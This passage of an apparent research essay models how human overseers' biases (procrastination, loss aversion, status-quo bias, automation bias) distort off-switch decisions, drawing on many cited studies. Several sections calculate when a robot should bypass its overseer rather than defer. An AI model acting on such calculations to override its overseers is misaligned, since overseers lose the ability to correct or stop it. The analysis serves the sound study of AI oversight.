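She postpones whenever 0.7 × (10 + daily harm) < 10, which means whenever the daily harm is below about 4.3. From her silence, the robot can infer only that it is doing less than about 4.3 units of harm a day, and it learns nothing if it already knew that. Suppose it believes each day of running is equally likely to be worth +1 or −2 to her. She stays silent in both cases, so the average remains −0.5 a day, and under the silence test the robot should switch itself off. A press is still good evidence, because she would make the effort today only if the daily harm were at least about 4.3.

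A robot that misreads silence as approval makes a larger error if it treats each silent day as a fresh judgement. If it assumed each judgement had a 30% chance of error, it would multiply the odds that the overseer approves by 0.7/0.3 every day. Starting from even odds, it would reach about 4,800 to 1 after ten days, even though she had only postponed a single decision. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency stop as a noisy choice of when to stop, in which later stopping times are more likely the more reward the robot has earned by then. Under that model, a late stop is evidence that the earlier days were worthwhile.

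### Overseers who know they will procrastinate

The overseer in this example is naive, meaning she expects to behave better tomorrow than she does today. O'Donoghue and Rabin contrast naive people with "sophisticated" ones, who have the same bias but predict it correctly.

A sophisticated overseer predicts when she would shut the robot down if she waited. To her, a one-day delay looks like a loss of 8.4, a two-day delay like 9.8 and a three-day delay like 11.2. She is willing to wait two days but not three. If she expects that waiting would delay the shutdown by more than two days, she acts now, so the robot is off by the third day at the latest. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) works through this case of a two-day tolerance and shows that acting on the first, second or third day can each be consistent with perfect foresight.

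A long silence from such an overseer does give evidence about the daily harm. If she has been silent for more than three days, the daily harm must be less than 2. The total harm she tolerates by waiting cannot exceed about 4.3, whatever the daily rate, while a naive overseer's losses have no limit.

An overseer who is mostly aware of her bias may still delay forever. In the later paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin introduce people who know they have a bias but underestimate it, and prove that any underestimate, however small, leads to endless delay in some situations. Here, an overseer with k = 0.7 who believes her future k will be 0.72 never shuts the robot down. She expects her future self to tolerate a delay of one day but not two, so she always believes the shutdown is at most two days away, and she is willing to wait that long.

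Sophistication can also do harm. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine people with k = 0.5 and a cinema that shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on four successive Saturdays. In one version, a person must miss one film to write a report. In the other, she has a coupon for only one film.

| Person | Film she misses to write the report | Film she sees with the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 3 | 13 |
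| Naive | 13 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 3 |

Foresight limits her delay on the report, which is unpleasant now and useful later, but it makes her use the coupon at once. She knows that she would not hold out for the last film in week three, so waiting in week two would get her only the film worth 8. Half of 8 is less than 5, so she would use the coupon in week two. Waiting in week one would therefore get her only the film worth 5, and half of 5 is less than 3, so she uses the coupon in week one.

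Although most shutdowns resemble the report, some resemble the coupon because pressing the button brings an immediate reward. This happens when a robot's work becomes more valuable each week and the overseer collects whatever it has finished when she stops it. An overseer who knows that she gives too little weight to the future might then stop the robot in the first week, making a worse false stop than a naive overseer would. The same paper gives an example in which a sophisticated person does an unpleasant task earlier than she ideally should because she fears putting it off too long.

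Giving the overseer a better remedy can also keep a faulty robot running. Suppose pressing the switch takes an effort of 1 and prevents 2 units of harm a day. Waiting a day would seem as bad to her as 0.7 × (1 + 2) = 2.1, which is more than the effort of pressing today, so even a naive overseer presses immediately. Suppose she could instead have the robot repaired, which takes an effort of 10 and is worth 3 a day. If the robot would otherwise run for weeks, repairing it tomorrow looks better to her than pressing the switch today. But postponing the repair by a day seems only as bad as 0.7 × (10 + 3) = 9.1, which is less than the effort of 10 to repair it today, so she postpones it every day and the robot keeps running. This illustrates a main result of *Choice and Procrastination*, that an attractive new option can make someone do nothing at all. The model assumes that she can do only one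 of the two, so a switch that she could press while waiting for the repair would avoid the problem.

*Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* shows that naive people may put effort into starting a project and never finish it, particularly if the later stages take more work. In a shutdown with several stages, for example, an overseer might revoke a few of a system's permissions and never move its users elsewhere.

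Experiments give only partial support to this theory of foresight. In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) classified participants as sophisticated or naive and had them do a task on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants did it significantly later than the naive ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Teaching overseers about their own bias may therefore not make them stop robots sooner.

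### How strong is present bias?

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, the average k for money is 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For rewards other than money, it is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). The average for effort falls between the two.

The estimates behind these averages vary widely. The 2021 version of the analysis, Cheung, Tymula and Wang's *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, found that 57% of the estimates for money showed present bias, 36% showed no significant bias and 7% showed a bias towards the future. It put the corrected average for money at 0.87, so the best estimate has since moved closer to no bias.

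Studies of effort are probably the best comparison for a laborious shutdown. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) reviewed studies in which participants divide money or work between two dates. For effort, it reports a k of 0.90 to 0.93 after correcting for selective reporting. *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) found a stronger bias. Over seven weeks, its 100 participants chose to do 10–12% fewer transcription tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any later date, which implies a k of 0.83. Their poor predictions of their own choices imply that they understood at most 24% of their bias. An overseer with k = 0.7 who understood 24% of her bias would expect her future k to be about 0.93, far above the level at which she postpones the shutdown forever.

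Researchers disagree about what these numbers measure. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked participants to value $50 shrunk by 4% twelve times and paid immediately, instead of $50 paid in twelve months. The usual analysis still gave a k of 0.85, even though no payment was delayed. Some apparent present bias about money is therefore difficulty with the calculation. This problem does not affect experiments that delay both payments by the same amount and check whether people's choices change.

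Other evidence suggests that the usual methods underestimate the bias. Most experiments carry out only one of a participant's many choices, picked at random, so any single choice probably won't count. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, had people divide a long session of counting zeros between two weeks. When each choice had a 10% chance of taking effect, k was 0.895. When the choice on the day was certain to take effect, k was 0.281. The lower figure is relevant because a stop command normally takes effect for certain, but it is far from the other estimates and needs replication.

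The disagreement matters a great deal for the example of the postponed shutdown. A naive overseer facing an effort of 10 keeps postponing as long as the daily harm is below 10(1 − k)/k:

| Source of the estimate | k | Daily harm below which she never acts |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues, money | 0.938 | 0.7 |
| Imai and colleagues, effort | 0.90–0.93 | 0.8–1.1 |
| Reddinger, 10% chance of taking effect | 0.895 | 1.2 |
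| Augenblick and Rabin, effort | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| Cheung and colleagues, rewards other than money | 0.750 | 3.3 |
| Reddinger, certain to take effect | 0.281 | 25.6 |

Even the weakest bias in the table is enough to cause endless delay when the daily harm is small compared with the effort of stopping it. In *Procrastination and Obedience*, Akerlof (1991) makes the general point that repeated errors can add up to a large loss even if each one does little harm.

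None of these experiments asked anyone to decide whether to shut down a machine, so the last column is an extrapolation from choices about money and tedious work. Field data on late shutdowns would also not settle whether overseers give too little weight to the future. The economists Bisin and Hyndman note that delay can be the best policy when a task is more burdensome at some times than at others, so an overseer who waits until the weekend to shut a system down may simply be choosing the easiest time.

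## Loss aversion and the pull of the status quo

A loss-averse overseer gives losses more weight than gains of the same size. This can make her too strict or too lenient, depending on whether she thinks of the robot as normally off or normally running.

### Gains and losses from a reference point

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. It assumes that they judge each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, often their current situation. If x is the change from that point, its subjective value is

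v(x) = xᵃ when x is zero or positive

v(x) = −λ(−x)ᵃ when x is negative.

λ is the loss-aversion coefficient. When it is above 1, losses weigh more than equal gains. An exponent a below 1 means that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The theory also lets people distort probabilities, typically by giving small ones too much weight. The examples below leave out this distortion and set a = 1 unless they say otherwise.

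The best-known estimates are λ = 2.25 and a = 0.88, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper. Economists still use 2.25 in their simulations, although Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that it is the median for just 25 graduate students, who chose between lotteries without being paid for the results.

Loss aversion alone causes no errors when U is certain and being off is the reference point, because multiplying losses by λ never changes the sign of U. An action worth −4 feels like −9 to the overseer, so she correctly presses the off switch, while an action worth +4 still feels like +4. Loss aversion can even help a noisy overseer. At a Boltzmann noise level of β = 2, it reduces her chance of failing to stop an action worth −4 from 12% to about 1%, without changing her rate of false stops.

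### Risky actions and false stops

The trouble starts when the overseer doesn't know how an action will turn out. Suppose it has an even chance of gaining her 150 or losing her 100. U is now an expected value:

U = 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = +25

A loss-averse overseer with λ = 2.25 feels the possible loss as 225:

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 225 = −37.5

She presses, which is a false stop.

With these stakes, the action is worth taking if its chance of success is above 40%, but she requires 60%. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) bases a general measure of risk sensitivity on a ratio of probability thresholds like these.

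Her bias is equivalent to a threshold shift. If E is the expected loss, meaning each possible loss times its probability, she allows the action only when

U > (λ − 1)E.

Here E is 50, so b is 62.5, far above the action's value of 25. An even chance of +60 or −10 is also worth 25 on average, but its expected loss is only 5, so b is about 6 and she allows it. As long as being off is her reference point, b is never negative, so she never misses a needed stop. Her errors are all false stops, mostly of actions with large possible losses.

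Whether the robot should still defer to her depends on how much it already knows. Suppose she knows the chance of success, while the robot thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 30% to 70%. Bypassing her is worth 25 on average, and deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 28.1. Deferring to a loss-averse overseer is worth less than bypassing her if λ is above 1.5. If the robot instead thought the chance of success was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, λ would have to be above 6 for bypassing her to be worth more.

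### How loss averse are people?

The published version of *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates from 150 articles. It reports a mean loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 1.820 and 2.102.

Other analyses give lower figures. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart re-analysed the original data from 17 articles and found an average of 1.31. Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed only the lotteries in Brown and colleagues' data that had gains and losses of equal size and were presented in no particular order. Their estimate was 1.07, which did not differ significantly from 1, as Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) report in *Mimicry Without Understanding*.

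Part of the disagreement is about method, because an experiment can exaggerate loss aversion if it offers a wider range of gains than of losses, or if the safe option is also the status quo. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists five studies by Zeif and Yechiam with 2,001 participants in total. The studies presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, and found no loss aversion for small amounts of money.

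Measured loss aversion also depends on who takes part. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered people an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, which loses $1 on average. Only 28% of 437 students accepted, compared with 60% of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. The 87 experts who predicted the results were almost exactly right about the students but expected only 30% of the general population to accept. Across three surveys, about half of the population was "loss tolerant", with a λ below 1. The same people were cautious when they had nothing to lose, with only 39% preferring an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90.

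A loss-tolerant overseer has a negative threshold shift and misses stops, because she allows gambles that are bad on average. But Chapman and colleagues found that loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, and that only 31% of college-educated people under 35 were loss tolerant. If most AI overseers are graduates, the student results may describe them better than the national average does.

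For the robot that thinks the chance of success is between 30% and 70%, the estimates give different answers:

| Source of the estimate | λ | Chance of success she requires | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would just accept the gamble of Chapman and colleagues | 0.83 | 36% | 27.6 |
| No loss aversion | 1 | 40% | 28.1 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 42% | 28.0 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | 47% | 26.8 |
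| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 57% | 19.5 |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | 60% | 15.6 |

Since bypassing her is worth 25, the robot should bypass her under the last two estimates and defer under the rest.

The robot needs to know the λ of one particular person, so knowing the average would not settle its choice. *Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches* compared four statistical methods on more than 140,000 choices by 686 people. The methods gave similar medians for each group but significantly different estimates for individuals.

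### When running is the normal state

The off-switch game assigns a value of 0 to switching the robot off, but the overseer may have a different reference point. If the robot has been running for months, she may see its work as something she already has and would lose by switching it off.

Suppose a running robot brings her a benefit of 60 and an expected harm of 100, so that U is −40 and she should stop it. With λ = 2.25, her answer depends on her reference point:

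| Her reference point | What counts as a loss | What counts as a gain | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is off | The harm of 100, felt as 225 | The benefit of 60 | Press |
| The robot is running | The benefit of 60, felt as 135 | Avoiding the harm of 100 | Silence |

With the running robot as her reference point, she makes a missed stop. If B is the benefit she would give up, she presses only when the harm is greater than λB, so her threshold shift is

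b = −(λ − 1)B.

In this example b is −75, and she would stop the robot only if it were worth less than −75. The same bias therefore makes her too strict about a new robot and too lenient about one she is used to.

This calculation assumes that she weighs the benefit and the harm separately. Suppose the harm is an even chance of 200 or nothing, and she first works out the net result of stopping. She then sees stopping as an even chance of gaining 140 or losing 60, which feels worth +2.5 to her, so she presses after all. Showing her the net result in the interface could therefore matter as much as her λ.

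Her silence can be poor evidence even when she knows exactly how much harm the robot is doing. Suppose the robot knows that its benefit is 60 but believes the harm could be anything from 0 to 200. She stays silent whenever the harm is below 135. The harm then averages 67.5 when she is silent, so U averages −7.5, and by the silence test the robot should switch itself off. With λ = 1.96, U would average just above zero and the robot should defer. A press is reliable in either case, since she stops the robot only when the harm is about twice the benefit or more.

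### Status-quo bias

Loss aversion is one explanation for a broader tendency to keep things as they are, which psychologists call status-quo bias. If a change has to be better than the current situation by some amount c before she accepts it, her threshold shift is

b = +c for an action the robot has not yet taken

b = −c for a robot that is already running.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested for this bias with a questionnaire given to 486 students in class. In one question, students decided how to invest an inheritance. In some versions the inheritance was cash, and they chose between several investments. In others it was a portfolio already in one of those investments, and they could switch at no significant cost. Each student saw only one version. The predicted pattern was that students would choose an option most often when it was the status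 quo, less often when no option was, and least often when another option was. Across the main questions, 46 of the 66 options followed this pattern.

A simple rule summarises the results. If a share n of people choose an option under neutral wording, then

share choosing it as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83n

share choosing it as an alternative = 0.83n.

If two options would split people evenly under neutral wording, about 59% choose the status quo when one of them is presented that way. For a noisy overseer, this is a small threshold shift, about a fifth of her noise level s.

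But the rule also fits a different kind of error, in which 17% of people keep the status quo without considering anything else and the rest ignore which option is the status quo. Suppose a robot is so harmful that only 1% of overseers would keep it if they were choosing afresh. The threshold shift raises this to about 2%, while the 17% rule raises it to 18%. In the second case, an overseer's silence is only weak evidence that a robot isn't very harmful. The samples are too small to show which kind of error people make. For example, 3 of 22 students preferred a bid of $125,000 to one of $115,000 under neutral wording, and 7 of 25 did when the $125,000 bid was the status quo. The 17% rule predicts 7 of 25, and the threshold shift predicts about 5.

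Another question measured the bias in money. Students acting as the head of a consulting firm would pay about 10% of the rent to move from an older building to a better one. Students whose firm was already in the better building wanted about 22% off the rent to move to the older one. If loss aversion, with coefficient λ, were the only cause, the first group would divide the value of the better building by λ and the second would multiply it by λ. The second price would then be λ² times the first, which makes λ about 1.5.

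People also stick with a status quo that they chose themselves. In one experiment, students acting as airline managers leased either a small or a large fleet for each of two years, and could switch for free between years. Of those who got a bad forecast for the first year, 43% leased the large fleet that year. Of those who got a good forecast for the first year and a bad one for the second, 57% leased the large fleet in the second year. The two groups had only 23 and 28 students, so this is weak evidence, but their situation resembles that of an overseer who approves a system in good conditions and keeps it when conditions get worse.

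All these choices were hypothetical. Samuelson and Zeckhauser argue that the bias should be stronger in real life, where people may have defended their earlier decision in public or may not notice that there is a decision to make. They also found a substantial bias in the real choices that Harvard employees made about health insurance and that university teachers made about retirement savings. When they told the students about the pattern, most accepted that it existed but doubted that it applied to them.

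In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with 311 and then 316 Americans recruited online. The bias appeared again in questions about a safety budget, an investment portfolio and a job offer, with effects similar to the original ones or larger. It was mostly absent from a question about the colour of a new car. The researchers suggest that changing the colour costs nothing and its result is certain, while changing jobs involves effort and uncertainty even if the question doesn't mention them. Shutting down a working system is more like changing jobs, so the bias probably applies to it.

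This explanation also makes it less clear that the overseer is making an error. If switching a robot off has real downsides, U should include them, and an overseer who hesitates because of them is right to do so. Only reluctance beyond what those downsides justify is a bias.

### Omission bias and failing projects

Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing over acting. It often has the same effect as status-quo bias, because doing nothing usually leaves things as they are. Xiao and colleagues treat them as separate tendencies, and cite some evidence that they operate independently. They come apart when something will change unless the overseer acts:

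| Situation | What happens if she does nothing | Status-quo bias favours | Omission bias favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot proposes a new action | The action goes ahead | Pressing | Silence |
| The robot needs her approval for a new action | The action does not happen | Withholding approval | Withholding approval |
| The robot is running | It keeps running | Leaving it on | Leaving it on |
| The robot is running on a permit that ends today | It stops | Renewing the permit | Letting it stop |

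In the standard off-switch game (top row), the two biases push in opposite directions, so an overseer with both may be roughly neutral. For a robot that is already running, they reinforce each other, which makes missed stops more likely. Designers can change the type of error that omission bias causes by changing what happens when nobody answers. A reviewer for Peer Community In, a platform for open peer review, similarly distinguishes the status quo, which is already in place, from a default, which is the preset option in a list of choices.

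Escalation of commitment means continuing with a failing project because of what one has already put into it. Status-quo bias does not require any earlier commitment, since Samuelson and Zeckhauser found it even among students who had inherited their investments. An overseer who takes over a robot from a colleague could therefore be biased toward leaving it running even though she has put nothing into it herself.

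Prospect theory can explain escalation without loss aversion. Suppose a project run by the robot has already lost the overseer 100. Continuing has an even chance of winning all of it back or losing another 110, so U is −5 and she should stop. If her reference point is still where she stood before the project began, stopping leaves her with a loss of 100, and continuing leaves her with a loss of either 0 or 210. With a = 0.88,

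stopping feels like −λ × 100^0.88 = −57.5λ

continuing feels like −0.5 × λ × 210^0.88 = −55.3λ.

She continues, whatever her λ is, because the second hundred she might lose hurts less than the first. If she had written off the original loss, she would see a gamble between +100 and −110. With λ = 2.25, she would value that gamble at −41.6 and press the shutdown button. Only her reference point differs between the two cases.

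An overseer who has spent months setting up a system may be reluctant to abandon it, even if the software was free. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated and extended a 2001 study by Soman that compared past investments of time and money.

### Robots that expect people to avoid risk

A robot that assumes people are only noisy cannot predict that most of them will choose the worse of two options, because a Boltzmann error rate never exceeds 50%. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik et al., 2020) compares this "noisy rational" model with a "risk-aware" one, which uses the same logistic choice rule but replaces each option's expected reward with its subjective value under prospect theory, including distorted probabilities.

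In the first experiment, 30 people recruited online imagined that they were returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. They would get a $500 ticket if they ran a red light, and a different fine for being late if they stopped. The chance that the light would turn red was either 95% or 5%. Some versions of the question gave this probability, and some had an eight-second time limit.

Most people stopped in every version, although accelerating was better at 5%. They chose the better option 93% of the time when the expected rewards were far apart, so carelessness alone doesn't explain this. Kwon and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of the mismatch between its predictions and people's choices, where lower is better. The risk-aware model scored −5.7 and the noisy one −3.3. The risk-aware model's advantage came entirely from the 5% case, and the two models did about equally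 well at 95%.

The second experiment involved building a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower was worth 20 points. An unstable one was worth 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 online participants preferred the stable tower. The risk-aware model scored −8.7, compared with −1.3 for the noisy one.

Ten people then built towers with the real robot and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy rational robot predicted they would build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup they wanted. They finished significantly faster with the risk-aware robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance. They also slightly preferred working with it, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

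The prediction scores are less impressive than they look because, in the online tower study, Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them, and the risk-aware model has more parameters. They acknowledge that this model could overfit when data is scarce. The test with the real robot is more convincing because it measured whether the predictions were useful, but it had only ten participants.

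Neither experiment measures loss aversion, because the towers offered only gains and the traffic light offered only penalties. As Brown and colleagues explain, the loss-aversion parameter λ can be identified only from gambles that mix gains and losses, since it cancels out when every outcome is a loss. The curvature of the value function alone can explain the choice of tower. With a = 0.88, a certain 20 points feels like 14.0 and a 20% chance of 105 feels like 12.0. The study therefore supports modelling people's predictable departures from expected value, but a robot cannot use it to predict how an overseer will weigh the harm of an action against its benefits.

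The risk-aware robot must also know the rewards and probabilities the person faces. In the off-switch game, the overseer's answer is valuable because the robot doesn't know these. A robot could still use the model by working out what the overseer would do for each value of U it considers possible, then applying the press and silence tests.

A loss-averse person's behaviour may be no more informative about her goals than a rational person's, even to a robot that knows exactly how loss averse she is. Chan and colleagues simulated loss aversion by giving a reward r a subjective value of log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size a value of −c log(1 + r). When the robot knew c, the loss-averse person never revealed more about her goals than a perfectly rational one. With every other bias they tested, the person revealed more than a rational one at some strength of the bias, at least in their randomly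 generated decision problems.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) present a method that avoids modelling the bias in detail. It applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They mention prospect theory as one reason why those choices may be distorted. A second language model estimates the probability that a bias influenced each choice, and training treats choices that are more likely to be biased as noisier and gives them less weight. They tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases such as the sunk-cost fallacy, with labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The resulting models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way.

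The method takes into account the answer a person gave as well as the situation she was in, which would suit the off-switch game. If a loss-averse overseer's reference point is the robot being off, she demands better odds than an unbiased person before she allows a risky action. Her pressing the switch is therefore weak evidence that the action is bad, while her not pressing it is stronger evidence that the action is good than it would be from an unbiased person. Giving her press less weight captures part of this but not the direction of her error, so a robot using this method would learn less from her press than one that accounted for the shift in her threshold.

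If the robot is a language model, describing the overseer's bias to it could also affect its own judgement. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, one of three meta-analyses of loss aversion and asked them to accept or reject gambles. The more loss aversion the paper reported, the more the models showed in their choices, even though the papers described it as a bias. A robot that took on its overseer's loss aversion would have a distorted estimate of U before it asked her anything.

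## Overseers who trust the robot too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people follow a machine's wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the machine's judgement is better than their own.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake that clinicians make because of the bias toward trusting a machine. A clinician makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice despite having information against it. She makes an omission error when she fails to act because the machine did not prompt her. For an overseer with an off switch, either error usually means failing to stop the robot when she should. She lets a bad proposal through,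 or she leaves a faulty robot running because it raised no alarm.

### A proposal is also a recommendation

An overseer with automation bias might judge the same action differently depending on who suggested it, while a loss-averse overseer would not. If Alice were planning her trip alone, she might rule out the expensive hotel at once. When Rob proposes it, she may assume that Rob has already compared the alternatives, and say nothing.

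This is a problem in the off-switch game, where a robot sometimes has good reason to propose an action that it expects to be bad. Rob was in this position with the hotel worth anywhere from −60 to 40. Asking was still worthwhile because a perfect Alice would refuse a bad booking. If Alice takes the question as a recommendation, they each rely on the other's judgement and neither checks the booking.

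An overseer who accepts every proposal also makes the same errors as the robot, so she adds nothing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports this pattern in a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide accurately, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

Voting can make this worse, as it did for a panel with a shared threshold. If each member has a 60% chance of going along with a proposal and otherwise judges it perfectly, a majority vote of 101 members will approve about 98% of bad actions, even if they decide independently.

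### A model of going along

Suppose the overseer goes along with the proposal with probability t, whatever it is, and otherwise judges it for herself. Let V be the value of deferring to her if she always judged for herself. When she goes along, deferring has the same result as bypassing her, which is worth E[U] on average. Therefore:

value of deferring = t × E[U] + (1 − t) × V

deferring minus bypassing = (1 − t) × (V − E[U])

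Suppose the overseer goes along with the robot with probability t and otherwise judges for herself. This multiplies the gain from asking her, compared with bypassing her, by 1 − t. If asking is better when she always judges for herself, it remains better for any t below 1. If she is so strict that the robot should bypass her, over-trust makes asking less harmful, but bypassing her is still better for any t below 1. At t = 1, the two options are equally good.

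Deferring can, however, be worth less than switching off. For the earlier action worth +10 or −20, and an overseer who is perfect when she judges for herself, deferring is worth 7 − 6t if the chance of +10 is the original 0.7. That is never less than the value of bypassing her. If the chance is 0.6, acting is worth −2 and deferring is worth 6 − 8t. Deferring then has a negative value once t is above 0.75, and the robot should switch itself off.

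| Chance of going along (t) | Value of deferring, 0.7 chance of +10 | Value of deferring, 0.6 chance of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Robot's best alternative | 1.0 (bypass) | 0 (switch off) |

The limit of 0.75 applies only to someone whose own judgement is perfect. When E[U] is negative and V is positive, the general limit is

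t = V / (V − E[U]).

If an overseer is wrong 30% of the time when she judges for herself, V is 1.8 in the second case, so the robot should switch itself off when t is above about 0.47.

The model also assumes that she is equally likely to go along with good and bad proposals. This assumption fails if whatever misled the robot misleads her too. For example, a faulty sensor could make an action look safe to the robot and, through the robot's summary, to her. Suppose she goes along with 40% of the good proposals and 90% of the bad ones. With a 0.6 chance of +10, she goes along with 60% of proposals overall, which is below the limit. But if she is otherwise perfect, only her rate on bad proposals affects the value of deferring to her, which is 6 − 8 × 0.9 = −1.2.

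Accepting a robot's proposal without checking it can be reasonable, because checking takes effort. If 30% of proposals cause a loss of 20, a perfect check prevents an average loss of 6 per proposal. If only one in a thousand causes that loss, the check prevents an average loss of 0.02, and a sensible overseer might skip it. An overseer trusts the robot too much only if she checks less than the robot's record and the stakes justify.

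### Why a press is strong evidence and silence is weak

An overseer of this kind presses only when she has judged for herself, so her press is as informative as it would be if she had no automation bias. If her own judgement is perfect, a press proves that the action is bad. If she is wrong 30% of the time, she is about 2.3 times as likely to press for a bad action as for a good one, whatever t is.

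The overseer's silence can mean that she approves of the action or that she is just going along with the robot. At t = 0, the overseer with the 30% error rate is 2.3 times as likely to stay silent about a good action as about a bad one, but at t = 0.75 the ratio is only 1.12. Even if her judgement is perfect, her silence at t = 0.75 raises the chance that the action is good only from 60% to 67%. At 67% the possible gain and loss balance exactly, so t = 0.75 is the point where the robot should stop asking.

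If an overseer approves 99 proposals in a row, most of them without looking, and then objects to the next one, her objection may be the only one of her answers that contains any information. A robot could easily mistake it for a slip because she approved all the others.

### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving people wrong advice on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

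Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

These figures give a rough estimate of t. If a radiologist judging for herself is right with probability a, she is right with probability t + (1 − t)a after a correct suggestion and (1 − t)a after a wrong one. The difference between the two is t, which is about 0.60 for the inexperienced group, 0.57 for the moderately experienced and 0.37 for the very experienced. The estimate assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others, which can't be checked because the experiment had no unaided readings.

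There are other reasons not to apply the numbers directly to hospitals. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, that it made errors far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. These differences could push the result either way, since frequent errors should have made the radiologists more suspicious, but the lack of consequences may have made them less careful.

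Two smaller studies did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers' ratings didn't change.

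The other study, which Sánchez reviews, tested for omission errors. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI failed to flag was 71% without AI and 39% with it. An overseer may likewise be worse at noticing a robot's faults when the robot normally reports them itself.

Some of this is ordinary reliance on advice. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

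### Wrong advice from language models

More recent trials have used language models, which give advice in fluent prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025 and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

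Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower on average, which would make t about 0.3. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. The course didn't fully protect them from flawed advice, but as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

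*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 fictional breast-imaging cases. The cases came with estimates of the cancer risk that were either sensible or deliberately wrong. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. In the malignant cases, where a wrong estimate could falsely reassure them, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7% with sensible estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones. The residents read text descriptions rather than images, and two radiologists decided the right answers.

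The table compares the estimates of t. Where a study has unaided readings, t is the proportional drop in accuracy from the unaided level.

| Readers | Right without misleading AI | Right with misleading AI | Implied t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 79.7% (correct suggestion) | 19.8% | 0.60 |
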